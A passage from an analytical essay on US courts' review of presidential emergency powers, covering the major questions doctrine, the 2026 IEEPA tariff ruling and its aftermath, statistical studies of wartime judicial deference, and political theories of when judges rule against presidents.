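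Its supporters disagree about why the rule is justified. Justice Neil Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's lawmaking power, which Congress may find almost impossible to take back once courts have read a statute as giving it away. Justice Amy Coney Barrett regards the rule as common sense about language. Her example in *Nebraska* was a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. A weekend at a distant amusement park would fit the words but not what the parent meant. Barrett worries that Gorsuch's version could lead judges to reject the best reading of a statute in favor of their own preferences.

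Kagan doubts that judges need the major questions doctrine. Dissenting in a 2022 case about power plants, she mocked such rules as "get-out-of-text-free cards". The doctrine does give judges a lot of discretion, because no formula determines how large a question must be to count as major. But it has a practical advantage in an emergency, because a court can apply it without assessing the danger.

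### The tariff ruling

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) tested the doctrine on a president's own use of a declared emergency. Trump had declared one emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and another over large and persistent trade deficits. Under IEEPA he then put a 25% tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods, followed by at least 10% on imports from nearly every country. He changed the rates often. In April 2025 the "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods, which was tied to the trade deficit, rose from 34% to 84% and then to 125% within days, bringing the total on most of them to 145%.

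The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The government relied entirely on those words to defend its tariffs, because it accepted that presidents have no tariff power of their own in peacetime. It also argued that no court could review the emergency declarations behind the tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, without deciding whether drugs or trade deficits were really emergencies.

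Six justices joined the core of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion (Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B). The Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and a tariff is a tax. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do to imports, such as block or prohibit them, and none is a way to raise revenue. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

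Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine (Part II-A-2). Roberts pointed out that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years, and that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly in other statutes, often with limits on the rate or duration. The government had said the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, which made it hard to deny that the question was major. Roberts also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. He quoted Justice Jackson's remark in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that under the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president.

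Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without the doctrine. She found the ordinary meaning of "regulate", the surrounding verbs and Congress's practice of limiting tariff powers sufficient to decide the case. Jackson also consulted the committee reports on IEEPA, which described a power to freeze and control foreign property.

Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that tariffs have been a standard way to regulate imports since the founding. President Nixon imposed a temporary 10% surcharge in 1971, and in 1975 an appeals court upheld it under the same words in IEEPA's predecessor. Congress reused those words in IEEPA two years later, presumably knowing how the court had read them. This is a serious argument, but Roberts answered that one decision by a specialised court that had stressed the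 limits of its ruling did not settle what the words meant. Kavanaugh also thought the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress often wants presidents to have wide discretion.

Six of these nine justices have applied the doctrine to a domestic measure, such as student debt relief, even when it rested on an emergency statute. Only three have applied it when the president cited a foreign threat. In a future case of that kind, those three would need two more votes from colleagues who either distrust the doctrine or would exempt foreign affairs from it. The three justices who signed Kagan's opinion supplied those votes in the tariff case because they thought the text was clear, and they might not do so under a vaguer statute.

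The ruling also does little for a company facing one of the powers that IEEPA does list. The government had argued that a president who can ban an import can also take the milder step of taxing it, but the Court replied that taxing is a different kind of power. A president can therefore still forbid a foreign transaction, which may hurt a business more than a tariff would.

Thomas wrote a separate dissent that returned to the delegation issue from *Schechter*. He argued that Congress may freely delegate its power over tariffs, because importing goods is a privilege, but may not delegate the power to make the rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property. Gorsuch objected that earlier decisions had drawn no such distinction. If Thomas is right, a law that let the president seize American factories at will would be much more vulnerable to a delegation challenge than a tariff law.

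### How well the courts checked the executive

The Court ruled 6–3 against the government in all four of the large recent cases, so it clearly passes the tests of hearing the case and being willing to rule against the executive. The results are more mixed on timing and on what the executive did next.

| Measure | In force before the Supreme Court stopped it | What the executive did next |
|---|---|---|
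| CDC eviction ban | Almost a year | Let it end |
| OSHA vaccine-or-test rule | A few days, and only in part | Withdrew the rule within two weeks |
| Student debt cancellation | Not at all, because lower courts had blocked it | Cancelled smaller amounts under other laws |
| IEEPA tariffs | Just over a year | Imposed new tariffs under other laws |

The tariffs lasted so long because judges suspended their own rulings. The Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, less than four months after the first ones took effect, and an appeals court agreed that August. Both decisions stayed on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026. Judges were probably more willing to wait because the government can refund a tariff but would struggle to collect a debt it had already forgiven.

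Repayment does not undo all the harm from the tariffs. Rick Woldenberg, who runs the toy company that gave the case its name, told Education Week (2026) that the tariffs were "asphyxiating" the business. His company's suit was dismissed because it was filed in the wrong court, but the ruling that other importers won in the trade court protected the company anyway.

The government has refunded much of the tariff money after months of litigation. Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ruled in March 2026 that every importer who had paid was entitled to a refund. Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026) dates the first payments to about May 11. By August, refunds had passed $115 billion out of roughly $166 billion (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*). Importers still without refunds include many small businesses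 that made errors in their claims or could not afford a lawyer.

The administration argues that only importers who sued should be paid. It told an appeals court that Supreme Court precedent bars a judge from ordering refunds for everyone, as Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports. In October Eaton's court allowed a class action on behalf of more than 330,000 importers, which might avoid that objection. The government has until December 9, 2026, to respond to the importers' request for automatic refunds.

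Trump obeyed the ruling and ended the tariffs, but immediately announced a 10% global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used for tariffs before. Section 122 is for balance-of-payments deficits, and the government's lawyers had earlier told a court that it did not have "any obvious application here", because a trade deficit is different. In May the trade court ruled that this tariff was unlawful too, but gave relief only to the parties in the case. The government appealed and kept collecting the tariff from everyone else until the law's 150-day limit ran out on July 24. James (2026), in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, reports that importers filed a class action on December 2 to recover the rest.

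As that tariff expired, the administration imposed a third set under Section 301 of the same Act, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices. ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reports rates of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners that supply 99% of American imports. The official reason was that those partners had failed to keep out goods made with forced labor. Small businesses have also challenged these tariffs, arguing that the government's report did not meet the law's requirements. In November the administration proposed further Section 301 measures against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity, according to the president's trade office (USTR, 2026).

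The ruling had a practical effect because the replacement laws have limits that IEEPA, as the government interpreted it, did not. Section 122 caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days, and Section 301 requires officials to investigate a country and publish findings before they act. A president can no longer raise a tariff from 34% to 125% within days based on a declared emergency. India's rate was reduced from 12.5% to 10% during the Section 301 process, after some countries had tightened their rules on forced labor.

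It is harder to tell whether the prospect of review now deters presidents. The move to slower and more limited statutes suggests that government lawyers expected judges to enforce the ruling. But the administration kept using IEEPA to deny duty-free entry to packages worth up to $800, and it relied on Section 122 even though it had told a court that the law did not obviously fit. Even if the government loses the Section 122 appeal, it will have had the use of more than $31 billion in the meantime.

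## What do the statistics on wartime rulings show?

Well-known cases cannot show how often courts defer, because lawyers remember the unusual ones. Howell (2009), in *Wartime Judgments of Presidential Power*, studied the opinions in *Milligan*, *Youngstown* and *Boumediene*, three wartime defeats for presidents. Even there, the justices acknowledged that war can justify giving the executive more freedom. But Howell concedes that judges may write this to reassure the public, and that studying three cases cannot replace comparing all the challenges that courts decided in war and in peace.

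Testing the crisis thesis on a single wartime case would require knowing how the court would have ruled in peacetime. Justice Jackson guessed in his *Korematsu* dissent that the Court would refuse to enforce such a law if Congress passed it in peacetime. Epstein, Ho and colleagues point out in *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* that nobody can rerun history to check. They instead test the prediction that, among otherwise similar cases, people who claim a violation of their rights win less often during wars.

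### Matching wartime cases with peacetime ones

Epstein and colleagues collected the Supreme Court's 3,344 civil rights and liberties decisions from the 1941 to 2001 terms. They counted a case as wartime if the Court heard it during the Second World War or the wars in Korea, Vietnam, the Persian Gulf or Afghanistan.

A simple comparison of how often people claiming rights won in wartime and in peacetime would be misleading. About 92% of the wartime cases came before 1975, against 33% of the peacetime ones, and the wartime Court was more liberal on average. A high win rate in wartime could therefore be due to the justices' views rather than the war.

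The researchers dealt with this by matching each wartime case with a peacetime case that resembled it in how liberal the Court was, how the lower court had ruled, how prominent the case was and when the Court decided it. Exact matches are rare, so one version of the method combines these features into a single number, the estimated probability that a case of that kind would come up in wartime. It then pairs cases with similar numbers and discards peacetime cases that have no partner. If the pairs are alike in everything else that matters, any remaining difference in win rates is the effect of war.

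The study found that people claiming a violation of their rights were about 10 percentage points less likely to win during a war, with estimates ranging from 7 to 16 points depending on the method. Such claims have succeeded about half the time since 1953, so a 10-point drop is large. The drop was 13 points in First Amendment cases, 10 in discrimination cases and 8 in criminal procedure cases. The study detected no effect in due process cases, which include claims that the government took someone's property.

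Surprisingly, the whole effect came from cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals. Another 134 cases grew directly out of a war, for example through the draft or the military's taking of property. Among these, the researchers detected no difference between cases the Court decided during the war and those it decided afterward. This is close to what the eight cases from the Civil War to 1946 suggested.

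Epstein and colleagues think that in war-related cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask instead whether Congress approved the executive's actions, as Issacharoff and Pildes argue. They admit that they developed this explanation from the same data, which therefore cannot confirm it. They suggest that justices also keep the war in mind when deciding cases unrelated to it. Their example is a 2003 case on affirmative action at a law school, in which the Court gave weight to retired officers' advice that the military needed a diverse officer corps. The case shows that defense concerns can influence an ordinary ruling, but not that they always favor the conservative side, since the Court upheld the program.

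### Does the president win more often?

Many people who bring rights claims sue a state or a city, so a fall in their success rate during wartime does not show that judges defer to the president. *Voting For The President* (Howell and Ahmed, 2012) examined 2,193 Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the United States, a cabinet member or the president was a party. The government won 63% of the cases in wartime and 65% in peacetime, which gives no sign of wartime deference.

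But most such cases probably matter little to a president, so Howell and Ahmed looked separately at the 13% in which the solicitor general, the government's chief advocate at the Supreme Court, argued in person. Their fullest model compares each justice's votes in war and in peace under the same president, and adjusts for things like the subject of the case and the type of opponent. In the cases the solicitor general argued, justices were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to side with the government during a war. This estimate was not statistically significant in the main models, so chance could plausibly have produced it. It was significant in versions that used matching.

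Separating cases about the meaning of a statute from cases about the Constitution made the result clearer. In the statutory cases, justices were 14 to 15 percentage points more likely to side with the government in wartime, a statistically significant difference. There was no detectable effect in the constitutional cases.

The solicitor general's presence is only a rough sign that a president cares about a case, and solicitors general may choose the cases they expect to win. Howell and Ahmed also note that justices can choose the grounds for a ruling. If justices tend to cite the Constitution when they rule against a wartime president, those losses will be missing from the statutory group, and the government will appear to do better there than it really does. But in *Endo* and *Hamdan*, justices ruled against wartime presidents on statutory grounds.

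Studies of other courts and subjects give little support to the idea of general deference. Clark's *Judicial Decision Making During Wartime* (2006) examined a century of federal appeals court cases and found that judges decided criminal cases differently in wartime but showed no greater deference to the executive. In noncriminal cases, according to Howell and Ahmed, the government was significantly more likely to lose during a war. They also summarise a 2011 study by Nancy Staudt of tax cases, where the government has a strong need to win when it is funding a war. Staudt found that the Supreme Court was about 4 percentage points more likely to side with the government in wars for which Congress had to take active steps to prepare, but found no such effect for actual wars in general.

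Economic crises do not produce a simple pattern either. *The Political Economy of Judging* tests the theory that the Supreme Court defers to the government in recessions to help the economy recover. The economy did affect the Court's rulings, but neither that theory nor two rival ones fully explained how.

### How deference can rise while the win rate stays flat

The government's win rate can be misleading if the cases courts hear in wartime differ from those they hear in peacetime, a distortion called a selection effect. Suppose a court hears 100 challenges to the government in peacetime and 100 in wartime. The government has the better legal argument in some, and the challenger does in others. The numbers are invented, except for the government's total wins, which match the win rates Howell and Ahmed found.

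| Who has the better argument | Peacetime cases | Government wins | Wartime cases | Government wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 80 | 60 (75%) | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Challenger | 20 | 5 (25%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All cases | 100 | 65 (65%) | 100 | 63 (63%) |

In wartime the court rules for the government more often in both kinds of case, by 11 percentage points in one and 15 in the other. The government's overall win rate still falls slightly, because a larger share of its cases are weak. The government may be trying bolder measures, or people with poor claims may have stopped suing because they expect to lose. If the court had ruled for the government at its peacetime rate in each kind of case, the government would have won only 50 of the wartime cases, so the added deference accounts for 13 more wins.

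The distortion can also raise the government's win rate when judges have not changed. Suppose the government avoids a ruling in 15 of its 20 weak peacetime cases by giving the challengers what they want. Its win rate would then rise from 65% to about 72%. The government has done something like this, for example when it charged José Padilla in an ordinary court before the Supreme Court could review his military detention. Whether the win rate rises or stays flat, it therefore does not prove how deferential judges were.

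Researchers could solve this problem by matching cases on the strength of the arguments, but no database records that. Epstein and colleagues compared the facts of wartime and peacetime search-and-seizure cases and found no systematic difference. They also argue that if the government's wartime measures were more extreme, the true effect of war must be larger than their estimate. Howell and Ahmed found that the losing side appealed to the Supreme Court in 43% of wartime cases and 46% of peacetime ones, and that the Court accepted 11% and 8% of those appeals, respectively. These similar rates are somewhat reassuring, but the quality of cases can change even when their number doesn't, as in the example above, where the court hears 100 cases in each period.

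Howell and Ahmed's best test compares Supreme Court rulings from the 90 to 150 days before and after the outbreak of each war. The justices choose cases months before they decide them, so the cases on either side of an outbreak went through much the same selection. Justices were 26 to 36 percentage points more likely to side with the government once the war had begun. Among cases argued before the war started, the difference was still 20 to 35 points.

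These effects are very large, but they come from a few dozen cases across five wars. The Court also tends to take longer to decide difficult cases, so the cases it had heard but not decided when a war began may not have been typical.

### How much do the findings of no effect prove?

The two large Supreme Court studies each report an effect in one group of cases and none in another. These results alone do not show that war changes how justices treat the first group but not the second. The table gives one estimate from each study for each group, with a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard errors. The interval is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data.

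| Study and cases | Effect of war, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues: support for rights claims, cases unrelated to the war | −11 | −19 to −3 |
| Epstein and colleagues: support for rights claims, war-related cases | −2 | −27 to +23 |
| Howell and Ahmed: support for the government, statutory cases | +15 | +1 to +29 |
| Howell and Ahmed: support for the government, constitutional cases | −4 | −22 to +14 |

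The matched estimate for war-related cases uses only 62 of them. It is compatible both with no effect and with a fall in support for rights twice as large as the one in ordinary cases. Epstein and colleagues seem too confident when they say that their analysis would have found a large effect if there had been one. An unmatched estimate from all 134 war-related cases counts against a fall of 10 points, but only barely.

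A better test is to compare the two groups directly. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, the matched estimates differ by 9 points, which could easily be due to chance. In the other study, the gap between statutory and constitutional cases is 19 points, which is more persuasive but also falls a little short of statistical significance. The evidence that war affects ordinary rights cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does not affect war-related cases.

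### September 11 and COVID-19

Epstein and colleagues expected a long war on terrorism to push the Court sharply to the right in ordinary rights cases. Levey tested this in a 2013 doctoral dissertation, *Judging Civil Liberties During Crisis*, using 469 civil liberties and criminal cases from 1994 to 2005, when the same nine justices sat together. After matching, support for rights claims was down by about 7 percentage points in the 2002 term but up by almost 10 in the following one. Levey concludes that September 11 made the Court more conservative for two terms. That may be right, but the overall effect of the crisis was not statistically significant, and the justices decided only about 40 of these cases a term, so a change of 7 points amounts to about three cases.

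Levey also studied 1,389 criminal appeals in India's Supreme Court between 2000 and 2011. During international crises, mostly with Pakistan, the accused were about 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to win. Levey takes this to confirm that the crisis thesis applies outside the United States, but here too the main regression estimate was not statistically significant.

In *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts*, Mok and Posner found that governments lost 14.2% of challenges to COVID-19 orders. An earlier draft, which Posner summarised on his website, covered rulings up to June 29, 2021 and put the figure at 13.7%. That draft left out religious claims, although some of the challengers' best-known victories, including the one over indoor worship in California, were about religion.

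Mok and Posner describe the governments' 14% loss rate as deference, but without a peacetime figure for comparison. People bring many weak constitutional claims in normal times too, and if governments usually lose 14% of those, the rate would not show that courts deferred more during the pandemic. Mok and Posner also found that judges appointed by Republicans were more likely to side with challengers over guns and property, and judges appointed by Democrats over abortion. They conclude that courts should have deferred more.

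According to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic*, a team that included Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, collected only state and federal rulings from March 2020 to March 2023 in which a challenger won at least one claim. Community Commons' *Judicial Decisions Constraining Public Health Powers During COVID-19* gives the total as 112. That many government defeats may well limit what health officials can do in the next epidemic, but the total doesn't measure how deferential courts were, because it leaves out the challenges that failed.

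### Which findings fit together

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Judges seem to become tougher during a war on criminal defendants and other people with ordinary rights claims. Epstein and colleagues found this in the Supreme Court, and Clark found a shift in criminal cases in the appeals courts. *The Differential Effect of War on Liberal and Conservative Judges* (2022) reports that the change in the appeals courts comes mainly from liberal judges, who have more room to become tougher.

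There is much less evidence that judges favor the federal government in all kinds of cases. Epstein and colleagues found that the government received no more support in wartime when it was a party to a case, and its win rate was also flat in Howell and Ahmed's data. An effect limited to statutory cases that matter to the president could easily disappear in such an average, since the solicitor general argues so few cases in person.

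Deference may also be strongest at the start of a war. That would explain why Howell and Ahmed found a jump of 26 points or more when a war breaks out but almost no effect over whole wars, and it would fit Levey's two terms. Posner and Vermeule similarly predict that courts defer while an emergency is at its height. Neither large study found that wartime deference carries over into peacetime. This is some evidence against a ratchet in how judges rule, but it does not show that presidents give up the powers they have gained.

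The two large studies are harder to reconcile on the role of Congress. Both cite Issacharoff and Pildes, but Epstein and colleagues expect war to make no difference when judges are asking whether Congress agreed, while Howell and Ahmed expect a difference in those cases. Howell and Ahmed's result supports their prediction, but their data end in 2007. Since then the executive has suffered some of its largest emergency defeats in statutory cases, over evictions, vaccination, student debt and tariffs. The 15-point advantage may no longer hold under the major questions doctrine.

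### Why the numbers do not cover the seizure of a company

Presidents have seized companies too rarely for anyone to calculate a meaningful win rate. Howell and Ahmed come closest. Their 2,193 cases include *Youngstown*, and corporations were the government's opponents in 27% of them, but most of the cases are about much more routine matters, such as taxes and criminal procedure. In the statutory cases about economic relations, war still seemed to help the government, but there were too few cases for a precise estimate. Epstein and colleagues grouped property claims with prisoners' rights and disputes over which court may hear a case.

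The main American studies also compare war with peace, but a president can declare an emergency without a war. Researchers could not easily compare declared emergencies with normal times, because the United States has been under at least one declared emergency since 1979. They would have to separate serious emergencies from routine ones themselves.

Finally, these studies record who won but not what the winner got. Howell and Ahmed count *Hamdi* as a defeat for the government, although Hamdi never had his hearing. None of the studies measured how quickly a judge might return a seized factory to its owner, or whether the government would obey.

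## Does politics explain when judges defy a president?

Political scientists have two explanations for judicial defiance that would apply with or without an emergency. On the regime politics account, courts mostly serve the governing coalition and defy an executive when that coalition is weak or divided. On strategic accounts, judges avoid orders they expect a president to ignore or punish. If either is right, a president's political strength should predict defiance better than the severity of the crisis does.

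### Courts as part of the governing coalition

Robert Dahl, in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), doubted that the Supreme Court protects minorities from majorities. The Court had struck down 86 provisions of federal law by then. Dahl examined 38 cases in which it acted within four years of a law's passage, when the majority that had passed the law was probably still in power. The law was important to that majority in 23 of these cases. Congress and the president eventually got their way in 17 of the 23, though outlawing child labor took them a quarter of a century. In most of the other six, the majority was breaking up or the law was about to expire. One of the six was *Schechter*, which Dahl thought had rid Roosevelt of industrial codes that had become an embarrassment.

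Dahl's explanation was that presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average and chose people who shared their views, so the Court's policy views were "never for long out of line" with those of the lawmaking majority. Roosevelt battled the Court because he had the bad luck to wait four years for his first vacancy. Dahl expected justices to succeed mainly against a weak majority, such as one that had already lost power or was about to fall apart.

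Turnover has been less regular since Dahl wrote, and the same nine justices sat together from 1994 to 2005. Dahl studied laws that Congress had passed, but many emergency measures come from a president alone and may never have had majority support.

In *Interpose Your Friendly Hand* (2005), Keith Whittington asks why politicians in power tolerate judges who strike down laws. One reason is that friendly judges can remove obstacles the politicians can't remove themselves. The rival party may control some states, or powerful interests may protect an old law. A coalition may also be so divided that its leaders can't get a bill through Congress. By Whittington's count, the Supreme Court had struck down well over 1,100 state and local policies but only about 150 federal ones.

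Whittington does not claim that this explains every ruling. When George W. Bush signed a campaign finance law in 2002, he all but listed the provisions he hoped the justices would strike down, but they upheld most of the law. *Mastering the Cases and Delineating the Role of the Supreme Court* (Levinson, 2020) says that Whittington's later book, *Repugnant Laws*, covers 1,308 cases on acts of Congress. The American Interest's *Repugnant Laws* (2020) reports that the Court was three times as likely to uphold a law as to strike it down, and was very reluctant to strike down important and popular laws.

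### When judges fear defiance

Courts don't command soldiers or control government spending, so an order to a president works only if the executive carries it out. If the president refuses, the challenger gets nothing and later presidents learn that they can refuse too. Before ruling, a judge who cares about results will therefore estimate how likely the president is to obey.

Suppose a judge values an obeyed ruling at 1 unit and thinks an ignored one would do the courts 4 units of harm. At an 80% chance of obedience, the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4), so the judge should rule against the president only if the chance is above 80%. A less confident judge can turn the case away, wait, or find the measure unlawful without ordering anything the president would hate to do. The Supreme Court took the last course in John Perry's gold bond case. The justices had not seen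 the speech in which Roosevelt planned to announce his defiance, but they knew how much he had at stake.

In *The Semiconstrained Court*, Matthew Hall (2014) tested whether this fear affects how justices vote. He separates "vertical" cases, which lower courts can carry out, from "lateral" cases, which depend on officials outside the courts. If the Supreme Court strikes down a criminal law, trial judges will stop convicting people under it, however popular the law is, but a ruling against prayer in public schools depends on teachers to stop leading the prayers. Hall found that public opinion and the views of Congress influenced the justices most in important lateral cases, where officials might not comply.

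Hall had already shown, in a book covering 57 important rulings from 1954 to 2006, that the danger is real but limited. Paris (2013) reports in *The Nature of Supreme Court Power*, a review of the book, that other officials had much room to disregard the Court only when a ruling was both unpopular and lateral, meaning that it had to be carried out by officials outside the courts.

Many emergency measures are lateral, since the government can carry them out without a court. It needed a court to imprison Charles Schenck for his leaflets, but not to seize the steel mills or detain people at Guantánamo. Hall's finding suggests that judges reviewing a seizure or a military detention will pay more attention to politics than judges in an ordinary criminal appeal.

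The two Japanese American cases of December 1944 show that whether a ruling needs the executive's cooperation does not by itself determine how judges decide. Fred Korematsu was appealing a criminal conviction, which the justices could have overturned without any help from the army, but he lost. Mitsuye Endo won, even though the government had to act to release her from detention. A strategic account can still explain this if the justices knew that the White House was about to end the exclusion, because then the order to release Endo carried little risk.

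### Does the president's popularity matter?

A popular president risks less by disobeying a court, so strategic judges should be more willing to rule against an unpopular one. The table gives rough approval ratings from Gallup polls taken around the time of seven rulings.

| Ruling | President | Approval | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown*, June 1952 | Truman | About 30% | Steel companies |
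| *Dames & Moore*, July 1981 | Reagan | About 60% | Government |
| *Hamdi* and *Rasul*, June 2004 | Bush | High 40s | Detainees |
| *Hamdan*, June 2006 | Bush | High 30s | Detainee |
| *Boumediene*, June 2008 | Bush | About 30% | Detainees |
| *Trump v. Hawaii*, June 2018 | Trump | Low 40s | Government |

Truman is the best example of a weak president who lost. He had announced in March 1952 that he would not run again. His party controlled both chambers of Congress and Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices, so simple party loyalty would have predicted a win, yet his own four appointees split evenly. Many Democrats in Congress had voted with Republicans for the Taft–Hartley Act, so his coalition was divided on this subject, as the regime politics account requires.

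However, Congress's refusal to grant the seizure power is also the legal reason Truman lost. Process-based review and the regime politics account often predict the same result, because a coalition divided over a measure is unlikely to have authorised it.

Bush's record is weak evidence that judges defy presidents more readily when they are unpopular. His approval rating reached 90% soon after the September 11 attacks and was lower at each round of rulings, but the memory of the attacks was fading over the same years. He also lost every time, and the margin narrowed as his popularity fell. Appointments explain the narrower margin better than approval ratings do. Six justices ruled for the detainees in *Rasul* but only five in *Boumediene*, because Samuel Alito had replaced Sandra Day O'Connor and voted for the government.

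Neither theory would have predicted the lopsided vote in *Hamdi*. In June 2004 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, Republican presidents had appointed seven of the nine justices, and Bush was five months from reelection. Yet only one justice fully sided with him. Photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had appeared two months earlier, and perhaps they made the justices less willing to trust the military.

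The regime politics account better explains *Boumediene*, which process-based review could not explain. Republicans lost their majority in Congress a month after it closed the courts to detainees. In September 2007, 56 senators voted to advance a bill restoring habeas corpus, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. The justices therefore struck down a law that much of the new Congress wanted to remove but could not. Whittington's theory fits this well, although John McCain, the Republican candidate for president that year, fiercely condemned the decision.

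### One new justice and the COVID worship cases

In May 2020 a church near San Diego asked the Supreme Court to block California's limits on indoor worship, which capped attendance at a quarter of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. The Court refused, 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that elected officials should have wide latitude when the facts about an epidemic are uncertain. In July the justices rejected a Nevada church's request by the same margin.

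Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Roberts both times, died that September, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her a month later. On November 25 the Court voted 5–4 to block New York's limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with many infections. Each of the eight justices who took part in both the California and New York cases took the same side in both. Recorded infections nationwide were roughly eight times as high as in May. More testing explained part of the increase, but the danger had not passed.

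New York's limits were harsher than California's, and Roberts thought they might well be unlawful. He dissented because the governor had already relaxed them for the churches and synagogues that sued. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but the New York ruling would very likely have gone the other way if Ginsburg had still been on the Court.

The worship cases fit Dahl's mechanism unusually closely, because one appointment reversed the majority within months. The losing governors were Democrats, which also fits Whittington's point about justices restraining states that the national coalition does not control. But the coalition that appointed Barrett had lost the presidential election three weeks before the New York ruling. Its justices stayed, and President Biden appointed only one justice in four years, who replaced another liberal. His predecessors had shaped the Court that ruled against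 him on evictions, vaccination and student debt. A strategic account adds little to the explanation of the worship cases, since nothing suggests that governors had become more likely to obey.

### A divided coalition in 2025–26

The term that began in October 2025 was a harder case. Republicans controlled Congress, and Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine justices, including three appointed by Trump. If the crudest version of the regime politics account were right, Trump would have won nearly every case. The table draws on Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*, and adds the Chicago ruling.

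| Subject | Vote | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Guard in Chicago | 6–3 | Illinois | The deployment stayed blocked |
| Tariffs | 6–3 | Importers | IEEPA does not authorise them |
| Birthright citizenship | 6–3 | Challengers | Trump's order limiting it is unlawful |
| Federal Reserve governor | 5–4 | The governor | She keeps her post while her case continues |
| Trade commissioner | 6–3 | President | He can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will |
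| Haitian and Syrian migrants | 6–3 | President | He can end their protection from deportation |
| Asylum seekers at the border | 6–3 | President | Officers can stop them before they enter |

Justices Neil Gorsuch and Barrett, both Trump appointees, joined the majority against the tariffs. Fritze explains in *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* that Barrett and four other justices held that Trump's citizenship order violated the Constitution, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought it violated only a statute.

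Trump did much better with requests for temporary relief. In his second term up to the summer of 2026, the justices sided with him in 21 such cases and against him in six, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump's power but was unwilling to go as far*. They let him dismiss 16,000 federal workers, for instance. But a president chooses which defeats to appeal, so the rate may exaggerate how friendly the justices were. Morales (2026) reports in *A Troubling Milestone* that the administration filed 32 such appeals in 2025 alone, whereas the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in 16 years. The Court also ruled in June 2025 that trial judges lack the authority to issue nationwide injunctions, which SCOTUSblog calls a major victory for Trump and for future presidents.

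Aziz Huq, who had earlier criticised *Terror in the Balance*, told the ABA Journal that most of the justices support Republicans' decades-long project, and support Trump as far as he advances it. Conservative lawyers had long wanted presidents to control the independent agencies, but laws, some more than a century old, protected the agencies' heads. Repealing those laws would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, so a court that strikes them down gives a president the kind of help that Whittington expects from friendly judges.

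Tariffs, by contrast, divide Republicans. In October 2025, a week before the justices heard the tariff case, four Republican senators joined the Democrats in voting to end the emergency behind Trump's global tariffs. The vote came before the ruling, so it is separate evidence that the tariffs depart from Republican orthodoxy. Without such evidence, Huq's account risks being circular, because if the only sign of a departure is that conservative justices rejected the policy, the theory can never be wrong.

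Even so, a divided coalition explains only half of the tariff majority. The six Republican appointees split evenly, so the three Democratic appointees decided the case. The theory also cannot explain which conservatives voted against Trump. Gorsuch voted against him on tariffs and for him on citizenship, while Kavanaugh, as conventional a Republican as any of the six, wrote the main dissent on tariffs.

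Ilya Shapiro of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research group, told the ABA Journal that the justices were simply reading the text of the laws. ABC News' *Despite losses for Trump, Supreme Court enhanced presidential power* (2026) quotes the legal commentator Sarah Isgur making a similar argument, that presidents gained power over their own branch but lost power against Congress. This view fits the tariff and National Guard rulings well. But the dismissal ruling overrode protections Congress had written into law, and the justices also let Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid Congress had approved. This view also doesn't easily explain why the Federal Reserve kept its protection. AP's *Takeaways from Supreme Court term* (2026) notes that many experts see no principled difference between the Fed and the other agencies.

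Fear of retaliation explains very little about the term's rulings. Trump called the justices who rejected his tariffs an "embarrassment to their families" and attended the argument on birthright citizenship, but he lost that case too. His overall popularity cannot explain the rulings either, because the Court gave him control of the agencies on a Monday and ruled against him on citizenship the next day.

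Strategic accounts may explain the wording of the justices' opinions better than which side they ruled for. Leah Litman, a law professor at the University of Michigan, observes that when the justices ruled against Trump in his second term, they did not accuse his administration of giving false reasons, although Roberts had done so in a first-term case about the census. The tariff ruling also left him other laws to use, which made it easier to obey. But some judges defy a president even when they are almost certain to be ignored, as Chief Justice Roger Taney did in John Merryman's case in 1861.

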